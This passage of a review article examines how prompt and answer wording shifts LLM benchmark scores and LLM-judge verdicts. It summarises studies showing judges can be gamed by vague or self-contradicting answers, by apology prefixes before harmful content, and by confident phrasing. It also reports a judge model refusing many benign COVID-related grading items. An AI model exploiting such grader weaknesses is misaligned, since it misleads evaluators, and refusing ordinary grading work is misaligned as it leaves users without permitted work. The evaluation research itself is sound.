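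The judge also agreed least with people on NarrativeQA, with a kappa of 0.67. People agreed with one another about equally well, at 0.69, so the answers were probably hard to grade. The comparison covers only four models, and word overlap gives partial credit while the judge gives a yes or no. The result supports the claim that a crude text rule exaggerates sensitivity to wording, but it is much weaker evidence than the ARC-Challenge result appears to be.

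On MATH, a symbolic checker was almost exactly as stable as the judge. Rule-based grading therefore doesn't always make a model look sensitive to wording, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. However, the MATH prompts were a mild test because their wording varied little beyond headings such as "Problem" and "Solution", and all of them included worked examples. The examples probably kept the answers in a form the checker could read, whatever the headings.

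### What people found in the answers

Hua and colleagues' human check provides the best evidence that much of the variation came from the grader. For each benchmark, they took one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, 600 in all. The model was Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1 mini for the rest. Three students compared each answer with the reference, and the majority decided whether it matched.

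These labels limit how much accuracy can have changed between templates. A question that the model gets right under every template, or wrong under every template, adds nothing to the difference between two templates' scores. On ARC-Challenge, people judged Gemma-2's answers to be all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions, so its accuracy on the sample can't have varied by more than 14 points. Log-likelihood scoring gave a range of 65 points on the full benchmark. The sample had only fifty questions, but sampling error is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

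The same labels show that some sensitivity is real. On GPQA Diamond, correctness changed under at least one template for 48% of the questions. This figure is higher than it would be for two templates, because a question counts even if only one of the 12 templates gives a different result. Hua and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa with the templates as raters, which was 0.67 for GPQA. If Gemma-2 was right on 30% to 50% of the questions, this implies that correctness differed between two templates on about 15% of the questions, on average.

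Gemma-2 probably didn't know the answers to many of these questions, and slightly different wording can change a guess. Random sampling is a less likely explanation, because the researchers had the models always choose the most probable next token. But they don't report how much the answers varied when the same prompt was repeated. This matters more for GPT-4.1 mini, since the outputs of models accessed through a company's servers can vary even with that setting.

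A model's overall score can stay steady across wordings even when many of its answers change. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model answers 480 of them correctly under only half of the possible wordings, with the half chosen at random for each question. Under any one wording, it will get about 240 of these right, with a standard deviation of around 11, so its accuracy will vary with a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points. That is stable enough for comparing most models, but a user who asks one of the 480 questions has only an even chance of getting a right answer.

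### Could a lenient judge hide the variation?

A judge that accepts nearly every answer would make any model look stable. To get the measured change in a model's accuracy, multiply the true change by the judge's recall minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Gaps between models shrink by the same factor. If a judge accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones, measured changes are 30% smaller than the true ones.

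This can't explain the ARC-Challenge result. Shrinking a standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.005 would require a factor of about 0.02, which would mean the judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, but its kappa with people on Gemma-2's answers was 0.98. Uniform leniency wouldn't explain the more stable rankings either, because it leaves the models' order unchanged.

Leniency is a more serious concern for free-text answers. The good judges that Thakur and colleagues tested accepted most incomplete answers, so the scores they give may not change if a reworded prompt makes a model's answers less complete. Multiple-choice answers can't be incomplete, but NarrativeQA answers can, and the judge agreed less with people there, so it may have missed some variation. Hua and colleagues also kept the judge prompt fixed within each benchmark, although *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026)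 reports that rewording a judge prompt can change verdicts.

### When the question itself changes

Mizrahi et al. and Hua et al. reworded the instructions around a question but not the question itself. Rewording the instructions mainly affects the form of the answer, and so how well a grader can read it. Rewording the question can also affect what the model recalls or change what the correct answer is.

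Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, kept the instruction fixed and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested 34 models, which had to reply with only an option number. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, one did better and five showed little change. Average accuracy was 0.54 on the paraphrases and about 0.59 on the original questions, though the two averages may not cover the same questions. The models' ranking barely changed, with Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. The average model changed its answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions.

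Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable first token as the answer instead of using string matching or a judge, and the results suggest that this failed for some models. Six of the 34 models, from several developers, had the same accuracy to within a point on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if the scorer recorded the same option for every question. This would also help explain their finding that weaker models were often the most consistent, since a model stuck on one option never changes its answer.

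Another weakness is that nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. Models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases increased, which Lunardi and colleagues took as a sign of the paraphrases' quality. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so bad paraphrases would have passed this test too. GPT-4o mini was also told to complete any sentence fragments. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, models choose the best continuation of a passage, so a paraphrase that completes the passage may change the task.

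Some of the fall may also occur because models saw these public questions in training and memorised them, an advantage that paraphrasing removes. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this, but the link they found with the benchmark's age wasn't statistically significant.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 23 models and a different grader for each of three benchmarks. One set of rewordings replaced words with synonyms, and the other rearranged sentences, for example from active to passive. The table gives the average fall in score and, in brackets, Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings.

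| Benchmark | Grader | New words | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | Exact match | 7.7 points (0.98) | 1.6 points (0.99) |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | Word overlap | 3.4 points (0.93) | 2.7 points (0.87) |
| AMEGA, clinical questions | Judge, out of 50 | 1.25 points (0.89) | 0.54 points (0.87) |

The large fall in MMLU scores partly reflects damaged questions. In the paper's example, the synonym step changed the answer options as well as the question, turning Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities". A model that knows the usual term could reasonably fail to recognise the new one. Larger models' scores fell more, which fits this explanation, because damaging a question doesn't lower the score of a model that would have got it wrong anyway.

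Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD outputs by exact match, word overlap and similarity in meaning. With new words, the average score fell by 4.2 points by exact match, 3.4 by word overlap and 1.8 by similarity. The smaller fall in similarity is weak evidence that strict grading exaggerates sensitivity, because the similarity measure gives partial credit, which compresses every difference. The average original score was about 73 by exact match and 92 by similarity, so the shortfall from 100 grew by about 16% for exact match and 22% for similarity. In relative terms, exact match therefore didn't exaggerate the effect.

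Scores can still fall when a judge grades the answers, as they did on AMEGA. Changing the wording lowered scores by an average of 2.5% of the available points, and the drop was statistically significant for nine of the 23 models. Rankings changed more than on MMLU, but most models' AMEGA scores were within about ten points of one another, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The benchmarks also differ in subject and type of question, so we can't attribute the smaller fall on AMEGA to the judge.

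## Does the wording of an answer sway a judge too?

A judge can also change its grade when an answer's wording changes but its content doesn't. The changes tend to be larger when the judge rates quality, as with essays, than when it compares a short answer with a reference. Even with a reference, some judges reject correct answers that sound unsure, an error that substring search doesn't make.

### Essays lose marks for informal wording

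Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each answer: one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two judges scored every version from 1 to 10 without a reference answer. Their instructions were to grade only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

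The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the overall figures imply an average change of only about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The only significant change in those two subjects was in mathematics, where Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing.

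The mathematics result is weaker evidence of fair grading than it seems, because both judges gave most of those answers near-perfect scores. A small bias against informal answers may not show up in scores this close to the top of the scale, and a judge that gave every answer full marks would also have looked unaffected by style. The judges' mathematics scores had almost no correlation with human scores (0.00 and −0.04), so they did not reflect the differences in quality that people had noticed. The human scores were all between 7 and 10, so the study contained no clearly wrong answers.

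Across all three subjects, Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with human scores, and Qwen's had 0.34. The narrow range of human scores would keep any correlation low. The researchers assigned one human score to each question, not to each version, so we can't tell from the study whether people told to ignore style would have marked the informal essays down too.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested whether style caused a judge's grading errors. It took 72 student solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard style, keeping the reasoning. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them badly, so style wasn't the main cause of its errors.

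### Hedging costs more than non-native phrasing

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran a larger test with newer judges. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers in four styles: native, non-native, confident and hedged. Six judges reviewed each version and rated it from 1 to 10. No judge significantly preferred native to non-native phrasing. This is consistent with the essay result, because the non-native versions were grammatical and publishable, whereas Jadhav and colleagues used phrases such as "2x is becoming 8".

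All six judges favored the confident versions over the hedged ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions an average score of 4.6 and the hedged versions 4.2. It accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers, and only the hedged version for 2.8%. Its scores for an identical paper had a standard deviation of 0.49, so a single pair of reviews is weak evidence of a preference, but random variation would not consistently favor the same style.

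Most of this effect seems to come from judges penalizing hedging. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six judges scored the hedged papers significantly lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher.

Part of the penalty may be fair, because hedging can change a paper's claims. In one of the researchers' examples, a method that worked "while preserving" a paper's content became one "seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could reasonably treat that as a weaker claim.

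Layout can matter too. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026, not the similarly titled study by Thakur and colleagues) compared plain prose with the same content formatted in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

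### Answers compared with a reference

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether changing an answer's text could fool judges that had a reference answer. GPT-4.1 mini and a small Qwen model first answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond normally. They then wrote longer answers, vague answers that mentioned several possibilities when they were unsure, and answers that gave the right option first and then contradicted it. Four judges compared the answers with the references.

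The altered answers mostly scored lower than the normal ones. Some of the lower scores were warranted, because the models wrote new answers each time and the content could change. For example, an answer that names both Madrid and Barcelona as the capital of Spain should fail.

On GPQA Diamond, when judges had to say yes or no, making the answer vague turned a rejection into an acceptance for 0% to 9.4% of questions, depending on the judge and the tested model. When judges gave a score between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, they scored the vague version higher for 13% to 49% of questions.

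These rates exaggerate the advantage of yes-or-no scoring because they count any rise in a graded score as a success. Suppose a change in wording raises a judge's impression of every answer by 0.05, and those impressions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under yes-or-no scoring, 5% of answers cross the pass mark and gain a full point. Under graded scoring with steps of 0.1, half the answers move up one step. The average score rises by 0.05 in both cases. Yes-or-no scoring has a real advantage when most answers are clearly right or clearly wrong, because few are then close to the pass mark.

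Under graded scoring, the Qwen model's vague answers averaged slightly higher than its normal ones in seven of eight comparisons, while GPT-4.1 mini's averaged lower in all eight. The judge Gemma-2-2B accepted far more GPQA answers than the other judges did, and sometimes accepted all of them. A judge that already accepts everything can't be fooled into accepting more, so a low success rate for manipulation doesn't show that a judge is good.

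*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to 2,000 answers from the study by Wang and colleagues, while keeping their content fixed. The judges had reference answers. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Original | With confident phrases | With unsure phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
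| Llama-3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

People were hardly affected. On samples of 100 answers, their accuracy was 87.3% for the originals and 87.0% for the unsure versions.

GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they sounded unsure (11.4% instead of 17.9%). GPT-4 answered 844 of the 1,000 questions in this test correctly, so sounding unsure would lower the score GPT-4o gives it from about 81% to 64%, with no change in its accuracy. These judges are old and newer ones may do better, but the drop is large enough to be worth testing for in any judge.

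### Safety verdicts on reworded and translated answers

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether judges repeat their safety verdicts when an answer is reworded or translated. Of the roughly 350 prompts, 300 asked for advice or decisions on matters such as credit, and the rest concerned violence and other obvious harms. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and Google Translate translated them into five other languages. GPT-4o mini also reworded each of the 300 advice answers in ten ways. Six judges, given no reference answers, answered yes-or-no questions about each version, including whether it was safe and whether it refused the request.

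The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and works with any number of raters. They treated each version of an answer as a rater. The table gives percent agreement across the rewordings, with alpha in brackets.

| Judge | Is the answer safe? | Is it a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9 (0.34) | 98.6 (0.63) |
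| GPT-4o mini | 98.9 (0.13) | 99.0 (0.74) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8 (0.65) | 98.9 (0.64) |
| Command-A | 98.4 (0.08) | 99.5 (0.66) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5 (0.49) | 99.3 (0.72) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2 (0.63) | 99.7 (0.82) |

GPT-4o mini looks consistent on safety because it called almost everything safe. If the percentages are averages over pairs of versions, it marked only about 0.7% of versions unsafe. When it marked one version of an answer unsafe, it marked another version of the same answer unsafe only about 14% of the time. Claude Haiku changed its verdict more often but used both labels regularly. When it gave one version of an answer its rarer label, it gave another version the same label about 76% of the time.

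Translation also changed some verdicts. One answer estimated a woman's credit score without warning about the estimate's limits. Gemini rated it safe in English and unsafe in Hindi, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. Judges were more consistent on the violent prompts, where alpha across languages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for refusal and 0.37 to 0.80 for safety.

Not every changed verdict was an error. Some rewordings made a recommendation stronger or weaker, and others cut an answer to a sentence or two, which could remove a warning. The study also has no baseline from grading the same answer repeatedly, so random variation may account for some of the changes.

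*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on repeated, unchanged answers as well as paraphrased ones, although most of its tests used only about ten items. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, four judges gave the expected score to 60% of paraphrased essays but only 37.5% of essays repeated unchanged, so paraphrasing had no visible effect beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency. On FORTRESS, a yes-or-no test of whether answers assist misuse, the figures were 57.5% for paraphrases and 83.3% for repeats, which suggests that paraphrasing mattered there. The judges generally did better on yes-or-no tests than on essays, but guessing would also be right more often with two options than with six.

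An apology can sway a safety judge even when harmful content follows it. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges on pairs of outputs that were identical except that one opened with an apology and a statement that it could not respond, so the correct verdict was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the apologetic version's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. The effect was smaller when the two outputs came from different models. In that case, adding an apology to one model's outputs raised its win rate by at most 15 points. Rewriting outputs to be longer hardly changed the win rates.

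### When a reference helps

A reference gives a judge something besides style to go by, but wording still sways some judges. In the study of uncertain wording, when Llama-3 70B had a reference, it accepted GPT-4's correct answers only 3.0 points less often if they sounded unsure. Without a reference, it preferred a stronger GPT model's outputs to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added unsure phrases to the stronger model's outputs. Part of the contrast comes from the pairwise format, in which a slight preference can decide between two similar outputs. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as unsure phrases lowered its accuracy by 19.0 points with a reference but by only 5.0 when it had to choose between a right and a wrong output without one.

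A judge may also ignore its reference. In the wrong-reference test from *Judging Against the Reference*, judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given.

References help most when a question has only one acceptable answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a reference helped judges on such questions but made them worse on news summaries. Showing a judge the source article made its complaints about a summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article can have many good summaries, so a difference from the reference is often not an error.

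The grading criterion matters apart from whether the judge has a reference answer. Jadhav and colleagues gave their judges no reference in any subject, so a reference can't explain why essays lost more than mathematics answers. Tone doesn't affect whether an equation is solved correctly, but the quality of an essay is harder to separate from how it is written.

### Different errors from the same wording

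String matching and judges can make opposite errors on the same text, or the same error for different reasons.

| Output | String matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| "CO2" where the reference is "carbon dioxide" | rejects it | usually accepts it |
| "I'm not sure, but it's carbon dioxide" | substring search accepts it | may reject it |
| An apology followed by harmful content | phrase search counts it as a refusal | may rate it as safer |
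| A good essay in informal language | has no suitable rule | may give it a lower score |

A string matcher's errors are easier to predict than a judge's because a matcher always follows its rule, while a judge may not follow its instructions. The essay judges penalised informal language after being told not to. Judges can also err in different directions. When correct answers sounded unsure, GPT-4 Turbo accepted them slightly more often and GPT-4o accepted them far less often.

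A judge that penalises answers for expressing doubt can also rank models in the wrong order, because it accepts a smaller share of the correct answers from a model that often expresses doubt.

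## Does a judge keep its verdict when its own instructions are reworded?

A judge run with as little randomness as possible usually keeps its verdict when answering a yes-or-no question or choosing between two options. In the largest study, rewording the instructions changed about three to six more verdicts per hundred than repeating the same prompt did. Ratings on a five-point scale changed much more often, by about 18 per hundred. Another study found far weaker agreement, but it used a stricter measure and longer prompts, and some of its rewordings changed the criteria.

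Hua and colleagues found that tested models look more consistent when a judge grades them. But they never reworded the judge's own prompt, so the finding doesn't establish how consistent the judge itself is.

### A judge can disagree with itself

Suppose a judge accepts an answer 90% of the time under either of two wordings. Two calls with different wordings will then give different verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but so will two calls with the same wording. Without a repeat baseline, which measures how often verdicts differ between calls with the same wording, a reader could mistake that 18% for an effect of the rewording.

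How often a judge repeats its verdict on an unchanged prompt depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. *Reliability without Validity* cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judges five times at temperature 0 with each of three prompts, and percent agreement never fell below 95.54%. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Some variation can remain at temperature 0 because small rounding differences can change which token comes out as most probable.

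Repeating identical prompts gives a useful baseline for the effect of rewording only if the judge runs at the same temperature in both tests. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on outputs that must satisfy several requirements, repeats identical prompts at temperature 1 but compares reworded prompts at temperature 0. The lower temperature keeps most of the randomness out of the rewording test, but because the temperatures differ, one result can't be subtracted from the other.

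### Subtracting the repeat baseline

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, sent each item to the judge four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. Their measure is

effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical repeats

Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Its ratings matched 77.2% of the time across the two wordings and 99.2% on identical repeats. The effect is 0.772 − 0.992 = −0.220, so rewording changed 22 more ratings per hundred than repetition did. The raw disagreement of 22.8% would have been a close estimate of this effect here, because the judge's ratings rarely changed on identical repeats.

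A short derivation shows how the measure behaves. For one item, let p_k be the probability that the judge gives label k under the first wording, and q_k the probability under the second. Two calls agree when they give the same label, so the expected difference is

Σ p_k q_k − ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²) = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

This is zero if the two wordings give every label the same probability, and negative otherwise. Almost any rewording will shift the probabilities slightly, so a result significantly below zero is not very informative. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested whether the loss was larger than 0.02, which they chose as the smallest loss that would matter in practice. They set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

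### What rewording cost 25 judges

The benchmark has 880 items from datasets that people had already labeled. Each item comes with two of the five instruction wordings for its task, and the text being judged is the same in both. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." All but one of the 25 judges ran at temperature 0.

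| Task | Items | Average loss of agreement | Larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 | yes |
| Say whether a statement is true | 250 | 0.057 | yes |
| Choose the better of two responses | 130 | 0.045 | not established |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | 0.034 | not established |

All four tasks passed the threshold when the researchers treated each judge as independent evidence, but only coherence and factuality passed when they grouped the judges by vendor. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so the same weakness in three Qwen models is not three separate findings.

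The loss on preference narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.042 before correcting for the four tasks tested and about 0.083 after. The paper's table labels 0.042 as the corrected value, but the mean and standard error beside it give 0.042 without correction. The losses on preference and relevance may still be real and large enough to matter, but there is too little evidence to tell.

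Coherence lost the most agreement largely because its scale has more steps. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is still about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point. A yes-or-no format can hide similar drift, because the answer can stay "yes" even when the judge's confidence in it falls.

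The wordings also define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent but leave the difference between a 3 and a 4 undefined. Only six of the 25 judges met the researchers' minimum of matching the human rating 40% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it 34.8% of the time.

The loss also depended on the judge, ranging on coherence from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models weren't steadier among the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the only family in which the researchers could compare sizes.

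None of these figures shows whether a verdict was right, because a judge can make the same mistake under both wordings.

### When a noisy judge looks stable

Subtracting the baseline corrects one error but can understate the effect of rewording when the judge is noisy. If a judge always accepts an answer under one wording and never under the other, repeats of the same wording always agree and the two wordings never do, so the loss is 1.00. If a noisier judge accepts the answer 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other, repeats agree 58% of the time and the two wordings agree 42% of the time. The loss is then only 0.16, even though rewording changes the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points.

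Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge's repeat baseline is below 0.90. This excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task with a result, including six on coherence. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the smallest loss on coherence, narrowly met the cutoff with a baseline of 0.902. Llama 3.1 8B had a baseline of 1.000, so noise may account for some of the difference between the two judges.

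The researchers also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that sent the model items in batches of fifty. They couldn't set the temperature through this harness.

| Coherence ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two wordings | Identical repeats | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called directly | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.206 |
| Called through the agent harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.124 |

The loss is smaller in the harness, but the judge was less consistent there on both measures used to calculate it, so an evaluator who looked only at the last column would pick the worse setup.

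### Refusals and unreadable verdicts

A judge may also give no verdict. The relevance items came from research on COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many of them. Its 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies in which the program couldn't find a verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same prompts.

Bellibatlu and colleagues left out refusals, because a judge that declines to answer hasn't contradicted itself, but counted unreadable replies as disagreements. Both choices affect the result. Sonnet's agreement across wordings would have been 0.746 if every comparison involving a refusal had counted as agreement, and 0.486 if every one had counted as disagreement. Leaving out refusals also hides the fact that rewording can change whether the judge answers.

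Counting unreadable replies as disagreements can make a formatting problem look like a changed verdict. The judge Sonnet gave unreadable replies 32.7% of the time in one half of the comparison and 12.2% in the other. It appeared to lose 0.158 on relevance, but the researchers don't treat that as an effect of wording on its judgement. Rewording can make string matching miss some of a judge's verdicts, just as it can with a tested model's answers.

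### The withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after reviewers examined it. They had described its 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks, but the items were written directly into the program's code. In every comparison of two texts, the right choice came first, so a judge that always chose the first option looked perfect. Eight of the nine judges did this on the preference task, and the benchmark recorded them as fully consistent.

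One of the factuality wordings also reversed the meaning of the answers by asking whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that the response was accurate. A judge that answered both wordings correctly therefore appeared to have changed its verdict. Eight of the nine judges seemed to change about 37% of their factuality verdicts. This near-identical rate revealed the problem, because such different models were unlikely to share it by chance.

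The researchers found and fixed further faults in the rebuilt benchmark. At one point, the pair of wordings assigned to a factuality item revealed the right answer. Some responses had contradictory labels, so a judge could lose points for being consistent. The researchers now recommend checking how well a rule that ignores meaning would score. In the current version, always choosing the first option scores 50% on both tasks that compare two texts, and always choosing the longer text scores 48% to 51%.

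In an earlier version of the study, which used three judges from one vendor, the researchers also concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that claim after testing 25 judges.

The researchers checked that both wordings in each pair request the same labels without reversing their meaning, but neither people nor models confirmed that the two wordings ask for the same judgement. This is probably a small problem, because the published wordings are short and look interchangeable. It is less clear whether the results apply to judges that reason before answering, because the researchers turned reasoning off where they could.

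### Five wordings of longer prompts

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by researchers at the freelancing company Upwork, used longer prompts with roles, criteria and descriptions of the scale. It combined 12 datasets with various criteria to make 33 tests, and ran each test with five judges and five wordings of the prompt, for 825 conditions. The five wordings were the original and four rewordings, which Claude 3 Opus wrote and people reviewed. The judges ran at a temperature just above zero.

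The table gives Fleiss' kappa across the five wordings, with the wordings as the raters.

| What the judge assessed | Answer | Average kappa | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported by the evidence? | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Is the answer correct, given a reference? | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Does it convey the same content as a reference? | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
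| Is the reply interesting? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Is the reply specific? | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? | yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Overall quality of a response | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Is the reply of good quality? | yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |

The overall average is 0.40. These figures come from the paper's table of results by task and judge. The paper's text gives lower averages, including 0.24 overall, with no explanation for the difference. This may be partly because the table leaves out the tests on summaries.

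Five identical runs gave a kappa of 0.89, so randomness can't account for most of the drop. At temperature 0.7, however, identical runs gave a kappa of only 0.39. Verdicts at that setting varied about as much between identical runs as the near-deterministic judges' verdicts did when their prompts changed.

Judges were most consistent across rewordings when they checked an answer against evidence, and on average they were more consistent when assessing correctness than quality. Having a reference didn't guarantee consistency, though. On correctness, GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 and Qwen3-VL only 0.20. Judges that compared an answer's content with a reference were no more consistent than judges asked whether a reply was interesting.

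Some of the low figures reflect changes in the criteria the judge was given. One version of the prompt for overall quality tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, among other things. Another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness, and a third lists accuracy and completeness. A response can be accurate but unclear, so a judge that follows these prompts should sometimes change its rating. The prompts for checking an answer against evidence differ much less in meaning, which may help explain why they produced the steadiest ratings.

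### Were people steadier?

The researchers also gave the reworded instructions to ten people, who rated 650 items, with at least three raters per item. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. This comparison favours the judges, because the human figure includes disagreement between people as well as any effect of the wording.

But the gap may be smaller than it looks. The paper describes its human figures as "normalized to 0–1", and kappa ordinarily runs from −1 to 1. If the researchers rescaled kappa to that range, their 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. People would still be more consistent than the average judge, but less consistent than judges checking an answer against evidence.

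### Unsteady scores and steady rankings

Rewording can change most of a judge's scores without changing which tested model comes first. In a separate test, the researchers ranked four models under each wording. On one set of conversations, the ranking for overall quality was the same under all five wordings, even though ratings of this kind had one of the lowest kappas. But for correctness on SQuAD questions, the average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18, and models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons.

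A wording that makes the judge stricter can lower every model's score without changing their ranking, just as a harsh string matcher can. The SQuAD rankings may have changed because the models' scores were nearly equal, but the paper doesn't report how far apart they were.

The researchers found no single wording that evaluators could adopt. The prompt whose ratings best matched people's varied between datasets, and its correlation with human ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's. Prompts that were closer in meaning, as measured by a language model, didn't produce more similar ratings.

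### Combining several wordings

Since no wording is reliably best, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends using several and combining the results. The table shows how each approach correlated with human ratings on the three datasets that had them.

| Dataset | Original wording | Average of five wordings | Rating given by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
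| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The last column exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out items on which no rating got more than half the votes. On tasks with more than two possible ratings, this happened 41% of the time. Those are probably the hardest items, and any grader looks better without them. Averaging keeps every item, so its gain of 0.05 to 0.12 is the fairer estimate.

Some of that gain might also come from asking five times rather than from rewording the prompt. The researchers didn't compare their method with five calls using the same prompt at a higher temperature, which would have separated the two effects.

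Five wordings cost five calls per item. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether the first rating would match the consensus, and used the other wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. They report that this preserved 86% of the decisions made with all five wordings and needed about two calls per item:

0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 4.25 ≈ 1.99

In this calculation, 0.694 is the share of first ratings matching the consensus that the classifier correctly accepted, and 4.25 is the average number of calls when it triggered more ratings. But the calculation applies 0.694 to every item, including those where the first rating didn't match. On tasks with more than two ratings, only 44% of first ratings matched the consensus. The classifier caught 85% of the mismatches, so it would have stopped after one call on about 39% of items (0.44 × 0.694 + 0.56 × 0.15), for an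 average of about three calls per item. The method still saves money on these tasks, but less than reported.

Yes-or-no tasks offer less to gain. The first verdict matched the majority 94.7% of the time, so extra wordings would rarely change the result.

### A smaller test with repeated votes

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on ten questions with two responses each. Each judge compared each pair of responses 20 times with one prompt and 20 times with another, and the majority for each prompt decided the winner. Changing the prompt changed the winner in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

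Using majorities removes much of the judges' randomness, but with only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%. The responses were also close in quality, which makes changed verdicts more likely. One prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it wasn't a strict paraphrase.

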